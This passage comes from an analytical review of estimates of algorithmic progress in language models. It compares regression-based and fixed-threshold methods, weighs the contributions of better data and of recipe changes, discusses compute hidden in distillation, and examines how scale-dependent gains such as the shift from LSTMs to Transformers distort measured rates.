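Ho and colleagues also separately estimated the effect of the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all large language models now use. Recurrent networks read text one token at a time and carry a running memory forward, whereas a Transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. Ho and colleagues modeled the Transformer's effect as a constant proportional reduction in predicted loss, which they estimated at 5.4%. They converted this to a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6× (90% interval 4.3× to 34.5×), or about 23% of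 all algorithmic progress since 2014.

That multiplier depends heavily on how flat their fitted curve is. On the Kaplan curve, where loss falls with compute as C^-0.05, cutting loss by 5.4% takes about 3× the compute. A test with longer passages might favour the Transformer more, since it uses distant context better than recurrent networks do.

### Later estimates by two methods

Perplexity on Wikipedia text is a poor guide to whether a model can write software, and these data stop in 2023. Later estimates use broader tests and newer models.

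One method tracks the least compute any model has used to reach a fixed score. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of index scores (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher listed the models that reached it in order of release and kept each one that used less compute than all the earlier ones. Scher then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time, and its slope gives the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach that score. The median reduction across scores is 16× a year, and a weighted mean is 57×.

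The mean depends heavily on the trend line for a score of 45. That line, based on six models released within seven months, has required compute falling at a rate of 30,000× a year. Without it, the mean drops to about 25×. The line begins with xAI's Grok 3, which took an unusually large training run. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less compute, but Scher points out that methods did not improve tenfold in that week. Still, removing both Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another compute-heavy model, from the whole analysis only lowers the mean to 44× and leaves the median at 16×.

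Scher calls this quantity catch-up progress. It can be much faster than improvement in what a leading lab gets from its own compute, because a later developer can train on the output of the model that first reached the same capability.

The other method fits a formula to all the models together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* merges 38 benchmarks into one capability score and assumes that

capability = k · ln(F) + b

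where F is training compute, k is the benefit of scaling and b is the quality of the recipe. The researchers estimated k from models of different sizes within one family, because these share a recipe. They then calculated b for every model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. With an average k of 0.168, matching a year of better recipes takes e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times the compute.

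The researchers estimated k from only twelve models, spanning three generations of Meta's Llama. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and progress of 4× a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give a k of 0.12 and progress of 20× a year. The researchers trust the Llama 3.1 result less but found no good reason to exclude it.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also uses a formula, but measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do software tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. Horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. Within two model families, 10% more compute lengthened the horizon by only about 4.5%, so effective compute must have grown roughly 14-fold a year to sustain the trend. Training compute accounts for part of that growth, and the remainder is algorithmic progress of about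 3.5× a year.

| Estimate | Models covered | Method | Fall in required compute per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023, pretraining only | Statistical model | About 3× | 1.5× to 64× (90%) |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Cheapest model at a fixed score | 16× (median), 57× (weighted mean) | 2× to 200× (80%), around an overall guess of 20× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Up to 2025 | Statistical model | 6× | 1× to 50× (95%, across Llama families) |
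| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Up to 2025 | Cheapest model at a fixed score | 10× | 2× to 400× (range of results) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Statistical model of time horizon | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95%) |

The rise in the central figures may not mean that progress sped up after 2023, because the later estimates include some gains from post-training, which Ho and colleagues left out, and every interval in the table covers the whole range from 2× to 37×. People who cite this literature give quite different numbers depending on which sources they use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2–6× a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives 3× to 60×.

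### The choice of threshold

Part of this spread comes from the performance level at which researchers measure progress. In image recognition, changing that level changed the apparent pace about tenfold. Epoch AI explained that an old method can reach an easy target with modest extra compute, so the new method appears to save little. For a hard target, the old method may need enormous amounts of compute or may never reach it, so researchers attribute nearly all the improvement to the new method.

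Language models show the same pattern. When Ho and colleagues looked directly at the compute needed to match particular models, they found that it halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2 (4.1× per year) but every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, another 2019 model (1.7× per year). Scher's annual rates range from 2× to 30,000× across thresholds.

Epoch AI preferred a statistical model for images because this method does not require choosing a threshold. It estimated a doubling time of nine months (95% interval 4 to 25) and attributed about 45% of progress to compute and about 45% to algorithms. However, the model yields a single rate only because it assumes the rate is the same at every performance level. If the true rate varies, the estimate is an average that depends on which models are in the data.

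### When better labs choose different budgets

The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted makes recipe quality depend on the date alone. This exposes it to the selection bias that Whitfill describes, because labs choose their budgets knowing how good their own methods are. In Whitfill's version, each model has a hidden quality ε, above or below the trend for its date. Leaving out the floor and the parameter penalty for simplicity, the loss becomes

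ln L = ln B − β · ln D − β_year · (Y − Y₀) − β · ε

The regression includes D and Y but not ε, so if ε is related to D, the regression attributes the effect of ε to D.

Whitfill explains why the estimate of β could be wrong in either direction. A lab with strong data engineering may have both larger datasets and better methods, which makes the estimate of β too high and the estimated rate of progress, β_year/β, too low. But if Anthropic's methods were good enough to beat xAI's best model with a modest dataset, and Anthropic cared only about leading, it would have no reason to use more data, and the estimate of β would be too low.

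Whitfill's proof also gives the size of the error. Let g be the true rate of progress, d the yearly growth in ln D, and κ the covariance between ln D and ε, divided by the variance in ln D that the date does not explain. In a large sample the regression returns

estimated β = β(1 + κ)
estimated g = (g − κd)/(1 + κ)

A negative κ inflates the estimated rate because it shrinks the denominator and makes the time trend absorb improvements that came from growing datasets. This is why a negative correlation made a rate of 45% a year look like 93% in Whitfill's simulation, which combined the actual dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues with an invented ε.

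Some evidence suggests that the real bias is upward. Experiments that hold the recipe fixed rule out hidden differences in quality, and Whitfill cites experimental values of β around 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' observational fit gave 0.04. From the ratio of these values, Whitfill suggests that Ho and colleagues may overstate algorithmic progress about ninefold. The factor applies to the exponential growth rate, so 3× a year would become about 1.13× a year.

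Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument", because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already offered a different explanation for the gap. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOPs. Over most of that range the Kaplan and Hoffmann curves have similar slopes despite their very different exponents, so the exponents can hardly be distinguished using this data. Ho and colleagues also considered whether leaving out the floor had lowered their exponents, but adding a floor barely changed the estimates.

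Whitfill's equations suggest that selection cannot explain the whole gap. The simulation results imply that datasets grew about 2.6-fold a year, so d is about 0.95. For selection alone to lower β from 0.37 to 0.04, κ would have to be −0.89. With an estimated g of 0.9, the value from Ho and colleagues' data term, the true g would then be about −0.75, meaning that recipes got much worse every year. That is not believable, so something else must explain a good part of the gap.

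The same equations show that a small amount of selection could produce the entire measured trend with no true progress. A κ of −0.49 would be enough, and it would lower β only to 0.19. Both calculations rely on Whitfill's simplifications, but they make the objection hard to dismiss even if the factor of nine is wrong. Besides experiments, Whitfill suggests looking for an outside event that changed labs' compute without changing their methods.

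### A best guess of 10× a year

Anson Ho of Epoch AI, lead author on the 2024 estimate, called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho's best guess in 2026 was still higher than the original figure, at about 10× a year including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

The interval is wide mainly because good data are scarce. An estimate needs a model's training compute, its release date and a capability score that stays useful for years, but labs often keep the compute secret and benchmarks soon become too easy. Trends fitted to only a few models can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute, which would imply that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, a year. Labs also publish too little about their post-training compute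 for anyone to estimate a trend in it. Some models also do better on benchmarks than in real use, though Ho thinks this makes the true rate only slightly lower than the estimate.

Ho still believes that algorithmic progress runs at several times a year, because different approaches keep producing estimates in that range. One approach is to compare models directly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which suggests 2× to 5× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds a 2025 guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a figure of 3× that Gundlach and colleagues inferred from the falling price of using models. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Amodei's figure is a guess and prices reflect the cost of running a model, not of training it.

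Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found that this uncertainty mattered more to forecasts than all other inputs combined. GPT-2 came out almost six years before DeepSeek-V3, so if efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's recipe should be about a million times as efficient. Ho finds that hard to believe because the two networks have fairly similar designs, and suspects that better data supplied most of the gain.

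## The view that better data accounts for most recipe gains

Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks the best argument for this view is one that AI researcher Beren Millidge made in 2025. Forecasters usually split AI progress into compute and algorithmic progress. Millidge would add data as a third category, and thinks a large part of what the literature calls algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

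Millidge counts few algorithmic changes in recent years that had a large effect. The main exceptions are reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on more carefully chosen text. Both depend heavily on their datasets. The data itself changed enormously, from nearly raw web pages to filtered text, text written by other models and examples written by paid experts, much of it aimed at the tasks that benchmarks measure. Surge AI and Scale AI, two companies that supply such data, each had revenue of around a billion dollars a year. Millidge also compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2, which has practically the same architecture and training setup but performs far worse. However, Qwen3's dataset was bigger as well as better, so the two models also differ in training compute.

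To isolate the effect of data, a lab would have to train something like a GPT-4-sized model on the kind of text used for GPT-3. Millidge expects that such a model would do much worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark, but no lab has released one and probably none has trained one. Without that comparison, observers credit the gain to scale or to algorithms. Published documentation doesn't replace the comparison either. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DataComp-LM* that the developers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma released those models' weights but described their training sets only in outline.

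Millidge argued from experience, without detailed evidence, that better data accounts for most recipe gains. Millidge proposed testing this by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute, and expected the data to make more difference than the architecture.

### Crossing model recipes with datasets

Patel and Han ran a small version of that test in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a published model recipe and a public text collection. The model recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Between those two, developers changed the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, how the network encodes word order, and the normalisation steps that keep its internal signals in range. The collections run from OpenWebText, a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily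 filtered web crawl.

Every run used the same tokenizer, context length and batch size. Loss can't rank models trained on different text, so Patel and Han scored them with OLMES, an average over ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. They turned the scores into compute multipliers as follows:

1. At each of five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs, train models of several sizes and keep the size with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same collection.
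2. Plot the OLMES score against compute, averaging over at least three runs that differ only in their random seed.
3. Take the score that the 2019 reference reaches at 10^19 FLOPs.
4. Find the smallest budget at which the newer recipe or collection reaches that score.
5. Divide the reference's budget by the newer one's.

Training with the newest data took about 8 × 10^17 FLOPs to match the reference, a gain of 12.0×. Training with the newest model recipe took about 2.7 × 10^18 FLOPs, a gain of 3.7×. Over six years, these gains average 1.51× a year for data and 1.24× a year for the model recipe. Changing both gave 1.57× a year.

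### Why the two gains do not multiply

Patel and Han also trained all 49 pairings at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOPs. A formula that adds one effect for the model recipe and one for the dataset explains 88% of the variation in the scores, which suggests that the two kinds of improvement hardly interact. If so, the combined gain should be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44×. But the estimated combined gain is 1.57× a year, or only about 15× over six years. Noise probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because the combined gain has a one-standard-deviation interval of 11× to 20×, while the low ends of the two separate intervals multiply to 26×.

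The additive formula gives the difference in score at a fixed compute budget, whereas a multiplier compares the budgets needed to reach the same score. Converting the first into the second requires dividing by the slope of the curve. If a new recipe leads by g points at 10^19 FLOPs, and its score falls by b points for every tenfold cut in compute, it matches the old recipe's score with 10^(g/b) times less compute. Gains multiply if every curve is a straight line with the same b, but may not otherwise.

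Here is an invented example in which the old pair gains 2 points per tenfold increase in compute:

| Change | Lead at 10^19 FLOPs | Points per tenfold compute | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model recipe | 2 | 3.5 | 3.7× |
| New data | 5 | 4.5 | 12.9× |
| Both | 7 | 6 | 14.7× |

The leads and the increases in slope both add up exactly (for the slopes, 1.5 + 2.5 = 4), so the scores are additive at every budget. But the product of the separate multipliers is 48×, while the true combined gain is 14.7×. The combination has the steepest curve, so its lead shrinks fastest as compute decreases. Curves that flatten out at higher scores would have a similar effect. The 88% figure can't rule out either effect, especially since only one of the 49 pairings combines the newest recipe with the newest data, and Patel and Han ran each pairing once.

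This affects how much credit data gets. Suppose all three multipliers start from the same 2019 pair. Data alone gives 12×, and adding the new model recipe brings the total to 15×, a further gain of 1.25×. In the other order, the model recipe gives 3.7× and data a further 4.1×. Measured in logarithms, data accounts for 92% of the gain if counted first and just over half (52%) if counted last, with a Shapley average of 72%.

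### Limits of the small runs

A gain of 15× over six years is also much smaller than the gain this view is meant to explain, which would be about 730× at the 3× a year that Ho and colleagues estimated for pretraining. On a log scale, Patel and Han's experiment reproduces about two-fifths of that. They suggest that some of the missing gain appears only at larger scales or with longer passages of text, and that some comes from changes they left out, such as better tokenizers. If most of the missing gain comes from architecture, data could account for most of the gain in their experiment but not most of the total.

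The choice of test matters too. The Pile, a collection from 2020, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. It draws on 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary records, and Patel and Han think that little of this helps with English multiple-choice questions. The Pile might well have beaten OpenWebText on a test of coding or legal knowledge. Patel and Han estimated the Pile's multiplier by extrapolating, so its exact value is especially uncertain.

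Tuning was also limited. Patel and Han treated the peak learning rate as the most important setting. For the older recipes, they searched for good values at five combinations of model size and training length and used a formula for the rest. For OLMo-2, they used values Ai2 had published for small models. They warn that their error bars understate the uncertainty in the model-recipe multipliers. One recipe, GPT-NeoX, beat the older GPT-2 at smaller budgets but fell behind it at 10^19 FLOPs.

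Small runs may also make old datasets look better than they would in a large run, which would run out of data. At the usual 20 training tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOPs processes about 6 billion tokens, fewer than the 9 billion in OpenWebText. However, Patel and Han think small models gain more than large ones from careful filtering, because they have little capacity to spare for junk.

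### Comparisons at larger scale

Li and colleagues built a benchmark in which entrants may change only the training data. Each of its five levels fixes the network, the training settings and the compute, which ranges from 2 × 10^19 FLOPs at the lowest level to 1.1 × 10^22 at the highest. The main score, CORE, averages scores on 22 tasks, scaled so that random guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100.

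Models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 138 billion tokens from one of four well-known datasets, scored between 34.2 and 36.9. Li and colleagues then used a simple word-based classifier to keep the tenth of a web crawl that most resembled answered questions and instructions, which raised the score to 41.0. The choice of target text mattered, because a classifier trained to select text like Wikipedia gave a score of only 35.7. With twice as many tokens and a better learning rate, the filtered data produced a model that beat Llama 2 7B by 5 points on MMLU with a seventh of the compute.

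Datasets ranked in a fairly similar order when model size or architecture changed. Across ten ways of preparing data, scores at the smallest scale correlated at 0.84 with scores for the 7-billion-parameter model. Scores also correlated strongly between the standard network and Mamba, a very different architecture.

Li and colleagues describe the gains from filtering and from a better learning rate as independent gains that stack. Their own numbers show a strong interaction:

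| Change | Gain on CORE | Gain on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate only | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Filtering only | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Both | 5.8 | 12.9 |

How much of the gain on MMLU is credited to the data depends on which change was made first. Filtering gets credit for 12.8 points if the learning rate was already tuned, but 9.1 of those same points go to the learning rate if the data was filtered first. Part of the reason is that MMLU has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%, and the models without filtering barely did better than that. On such a test, one improvement can fail to show up in the score until another brings the model clearly above chance.

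A comparison with about 300 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs is less favourable to data. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on two collections with their own carefully tuned procedure and compared them with Hugging Face's models of the same size. Their average scores on 11 tasks, in percent, were:

| Training procedure | C4 (older web text) | FineWeb-Edu (filtered for educational text) |
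|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 350 billion tokens | 50.6 | 54.1 |
| Nezhurina and colleagues, 300 billion tokens | 54.8 | 56.7 |

Better data added 3.5 or 1.9 points, and the better procedure added 4.2 or 2.6 despite using fewer tokens. This shows that ordinary differences in design and tuning can be as large as the difference between two well-known datasets. Both procedures are recent, so the comparison doesn't measure six years of progress in model recipes.

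Other results from the same project support the data view. Nezhurina and colleagues trained models of four sizes on nine data collections, and the gaps between collections widened as the models grew. The Pile stayed near the bottom, so its poor result in Patel and Han's grid was not just an artifact of using tiny runs.

The largest controlled runs here trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, cites Nvidia's finding that, at this size, models trained on its Nemotron-CC collection scored 3 points higher than those trained on the data from Li and colleagues and 7 points higher than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. Allen-Zhu also tested a change to the network called Canon layers, which pass information directly between neighbouring tokens. They added only 0.8 points on a similar average, but the modified network reached the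 old one's MMLU score with about 28% fewer tokens, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4×. Allen-Zhu's unmodified network also beat Nvidia's by 2.5 points on the same data and budget, so differences in setup and tuning mattered almost as much as the 3-point gain from data.

Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments suggest that small tests can miss gains from architecture. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gain from Canon layers was mostly smaller than the differences between random seeds. A run of that size takes about 80 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest. Their 3.7× estimate for model recipes may therefore be too low for large models, even if their runs were perfectly tuned.

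### Whether data gains last as compute grows

If a better dataset saved the same fraction of compute at every size, small experiments would be enough to measure its benefit. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They made 23 versions of a web crawl by filtering it, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite it. They then trained more than 2,000 models and fitted a separate scaling law to each version, measuring loss on the same test texts.

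The data changed the exponents α and β as well as the coefficients A and B. Versions with a higher exponent tended to have a higher coefficient too, so their loss starts higher but falls faster. The fitted curves therefore often cross, and a dataset that gives lower loss than another at a small budget can give higher loss at a large one. The stable rankings that Li and colleagues found may still be consistent with this, because those rankings come from models they actually trained, while many of the crossings lie on curves that Ardalani and colleagues extended far beyond their largest runs.

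The same problem affects their most striking result. Removing exact duplicates left 83% of the text, and they estimate that this cut the compute needed by a factor of 100. Their published constants imply a saving of roughly 13× at 10^22 FLOPs, which is about what it would take to train their largest model for their longest run. The saving reaches 100× only near 10^27 FLOPs. Much of that growth comes from the fitted loss floors, 0.50 with duplicates and 0.05 without. A floor of 0.05 would mean that an ideal predictor typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 95%, which is hard to believe for ordinary text. Deduplication clearly helps in these experiments, but the factor of 100 depends on an implausible extrapolation.

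Filtering may lose its value as compute grows. A strict filter throws away most of the text, so a developer with enough compute has to train on the remainder repeatedly, and each further pass improves the model less. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied this in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* by training models for many passes on small random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They compared their smallest sample, which had 670 million tokens, with five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it.

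For a model with 15 million parameters, four of the five filters stayed ahead of the unfiltered sample however long training went on. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five. Mohri and colleagues also added documents with their words in random order. Most of these additions eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model, presumably because shuffled text still shows which words occur together. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can keep good and bad text apart internally, while a small one has to share its capacity between them.

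Unfiltered text takes longer to overtake filtered text when the collection is larger. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb, a filter that keeps 13% of the crawl, after about one pass through a collection of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. From this pattern, Mohri and colleagues project that the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens would beat RefinedWeb at about 10^30 FLOPs, some 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run they cite.

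That figure is very uncertain. Ten passes through 10 billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model take 6 × 10^20 FLOPs, so the projection spans nine orders of magnitude. The small samples also contain far fewer duplicates than the full crawl, so the experiment hardly tests the value of removing them. If the projection is right, filtering still helps at every budget developers have used so far. The result is a reason not to assume that a 12× gain from data at 10^19 FLOPs carries over to the frontier, but it doesn't undermine the claim that filtering has already contributed a lot.

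Ho gives one reason to think that data still matters there. Capabilities had recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than methods whose benefits grow with compute do.

### Compute hidden in the data

Some apparent gains from better data come from compute that another model used. The low compute figure for Nvidia's Minitron, for example, left out the larger model behind it. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its larger teacher, BERT, and took 3% as much compute to train. If only that 3% counts, the recipe appears more than thirty times as efficient. Including BERT's training brings the total to 103% of the compute used for BERT alone, for a slightly worse model.

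The gain grows with the number of students that share a teacher. If developers distil ten students from one BERT, each uses 13% of BERT's training compute (3% for its own training and 10% as its share of the teacher's), and the gain is about 8×. With a hundred students, the gain is 25×.

Generating synthetic data can take more compute than training the student model on it. Generating a token takes about two FLOPs per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter teacher needs about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOPs to generate a trillion tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on those tokens takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOPs, about a third as much. The student's compute figure normally leaves out both the data generation and the teacher's training.

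Nvidia made Nemotron-CC partly by having language models rewrite web pages, so its lead over other collections comes partly from compute that the comparison doesn't count. Uncounted compute is less of a problem for Patel and Han's 12× figure, because most of their collections are selections from the same web crawl and they didn't study synthetic data.

Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, so hidden compute is unlikely to explain all of it. Hidden compute should also matter less at the frontier. If the largest model so far used 10^25 FLOPs, distillation can reproduce its abilities with less compute, but it can't show what a better recipe would achieve with the full 10^25. Frontier models may still be affected, since Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5.

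## The view that the largest recipe gains depend on scale

Patel and Han's small runs showed much smaller efficiency gains than Ho and colleagues had estimated. Gundlach and colleagues argue that such gaps can arise without better data, because a few recipe changes save little compute in small runs but a great deal in large ones. If so, small experiments miss most of the benefit, and estimates based on released models count the growing savings from old recipe changes as new progress.

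### How an old improvement keeps growing

A recipe change is scale-invariant if it saves the same fraction of compute at every budget, and scale-dependent if that fraction changes with the budget. On a log-log plot of reducible loss against compute, a scale-invariant change shifts the line left, while the simplest kind of scale-dependent change makes it steeper.

Suppose reducible loss falls as C^-γA under an old recipe and as C^-γB under a new one, and the two perform equally at a budget C₀. With x times that budget, the old recipe multiplies its loss by x^-γA. The new recipe reaches the same loss with y times C₀, where y^-γB = x^-γA, so y = x^(γA/γB). Dividing x by y gives the compute-equivalent gain:

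gain = x^(1 − γA/γB)

With exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, the gain grows as the one-sixth power of compute. A millionfold rise in compute therefore produces a tenfold gain where there was none before, even without any new inventions.

This formula fixes the old recipe's budget. If we instead fix the new recipe's budget at x times C₀ and calculate how much compute the old recipe would need to match it, the gain is x^(γB/γA − 1), or about 16 in the same example. The two gains agree only if the exponents are equal.

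### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters built from today's standard components. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and retuned the learning rate. They then compared how much compute each version needed to get to a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
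|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer's computation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| A simpler normalisation formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09× |
| Different learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05× |

They also built a "retro" Transformer, which undoes the changes to normalisation, the encoding of word order, the activation function and the learning-rate schedule together. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured gain was only 1.33×. Extending the same comparison back to the LSTM, the recurrent network that Transformers replaced, gives the measured 7.9× and predicted 21.7×.

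Gundlach and colleagues call these gains sub-multiplicative. They compare the effect to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where the engine may run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. But the term only fits gains measured by removing changes from the finished recipe. If two changes each give 1.1× when added alone to the old recipe and 1.5× together, removing either one from the finished recipe reduces the gain by a factor of 1.36. Multiplying the two removal factors gives 1.86×, more than the actual 1.5×, while multiplying the two separate additions gives only 1.21×. When removals overestimate the total, the likely reason is that the components work better together. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reads the result this way in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, describing the retro and modern Transformers as two packages whose parts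 work well together.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 1.33× figure comes from fitted scaling curves, but individual training runs give 2.7×, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55×.

### The LSTM and the Transformers

None of these gains is anywhere near large enough to explain the 22,000-fold total that Ho and colleagues extrapolated. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs and both Transformers at a range of sizes on the same web text. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to about 20 million. After subtracting a floor of 1.9 from the loss, they fitted a line to the best results at each budget:

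| Network | Exponent | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The two Transformers have nearly the same slope, so the components that differ between them give a roughly constant gain, though the small difference in slope would still double that gain over seven orders of magnitude. The LSTM's slope is clearly shallower. It needs 6.3 times the compute of the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times to reach a loss of 4.4.

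Gundlach and colleagues calculated the performance of their "Kaplan" Transformer instead of training it. It is the retro Transformer with its compute divided between parameters and tokens by Kaplan's rule, which later work corrected. They took the Hoffmann scaling law as true and worked out the loss a developer would get by following Kaplan's rule. Their formula gives almost no penalty at 10^19 FLOPs, where Kaplan's rule and the corrected one recommend nearly the same split. The gain from correcting the split is about 3.4× at 10^22 FLOPs and 18× at 10^24. It grows with scale even though the underlying scaling law stays the same.

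### How the gains add up to 3,360×

Extending these curves to the compute budgets of 2023 gives the following breakdown:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Kaplan Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Scale-invariant changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain. The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930×, and the later revision halved it. The 2.6× is roughly the product of 1.33× for newer components and 2× for mixture-of-experts. Gundlach and colleagues took the 2× from other studies.

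The total falls short of 22,000× by a factor of about 6.5. Data could account for much of the difference, since Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They cite Li and colleagues, whose best dataset was about 10 times as efficient as older ones, although most common web datasets were within 3× of each other. But Li and colleagues measured gains on benchmark tasks, whereas Ho and colleagues measured perplexity.

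The total also depends on which compute budget represents 2023. A gain of 3.7× from rebalancing implies a budget of about 10^22 FLOPs, which is on a trend line through many notable AI models, but Chinchilla used about 45 times as much a year earlier. At Chinchilla's budget, the same curves give a total of about 12,000×, so the gap to 22,000× could be much smaller than it looks.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, separates the growth in compute from the changes in method. It uses the first version's figures, in which efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOPs, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that 155-fold gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. On these figures, all the other changes together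 would have raised efficiency only a few-fold at that budget.

### Progress against one reference and none against another

If a recipe's benefit grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older recipe is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same design, a modern Transformer with mixture-of-experts, with more compute every year. The design's efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but its gain over a dense Transformer, in which every token passes through the whole network, is always 2×, so the comparison with the dense Transformer shows no progress.

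The 63% follows from the slopes. The gap between the LSTM and the Transformers grows roughly as C^0.33 to C^0.39, depending on the Transformer. Frontier compute grew about 4.2-fold a year in the data used, and raising 4.2 to those powers gives growth of 60% to 75% a year with no change in design. A forecaster who saw only the comparison with LSTMs could extrapolate rapid progress indefinitely, even if current models gained nothing from better methods.

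Byrnes makes the same point with a simple hypothetical. Suppose Transformers were N times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 budgets and 10N times at 2025 budgets, and nobody improved them in between. An analyst comparing the two years would find an extra tenfold gain, or about 39% a year. Byrnes concludes that, apart from the Transformer itself and the correction of Kaplan's rule, the core learning algorithm has probably improved less than tenfold since 2018.

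A regression over many dates and budgets can still make this error if it fits the same slope to every architecture. The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted gives LSTMs and Transformers the same exponents, so the LSTMs can pull the fitted slope below the true slope for Transformers, and the regression then attributes some of the gains from compute to the date. One reader objected that the regression would find no progress if later models trained with the same compute were no better, which would be true if each architecture had its own slope. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, writes for Epoch AI that regressions like this one "tend to assume away scale dependence" and that much of the measured progress may have come from scaling a few innovations.

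Byrnes also checked his account against nanochat, a small open model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on the CORE benchmark. Training it cost $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a reduction of about 600-fold. Byrnes suggests dividing this into 6× for cheaper hardware, 2.5× for using the hardware better, 8× for better data and only 5× for better learning algorithms. He chose these numbers to multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible.

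Another reader objected that the ablations tested only six components, while recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use many more, including the Muon optimiser, which may give a 2× gain by itself. A co-author of the ablation study replied that it covers progress only up to mid-2023, so it excludes these later methods. The objection applies more strongly to Byrnes's claim, which covers progress up to the present.

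### How far to trust the LSTM curve

The case depends heavily on one slope, which Gundlach and colleagues measured on very small networks. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip. Anson Ho of Epoch AI finds the argument partly persuasive, but calls the step from these runs to 10^23 FLOPs a heroic extrapolation over five orders of magnitude.

The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. The published curves imply that an LSTM would need about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOPs to match a retro Transformer trained with 10^22. The largest LSTM run used about 10^17, so the LSTM curve has to hold for another eight orders of magnitude. Even the 26× gap seems to involve some extrapolation, because the fitted LSTM curve doesn't reach a loss of 4.4 until about 8 × 10^17 FLOPs. The same two curves give a gain of about 1,300× if the Transformer's budget is fixed at 10^22 FLOPs, but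 only 220× if the LSTM's is.

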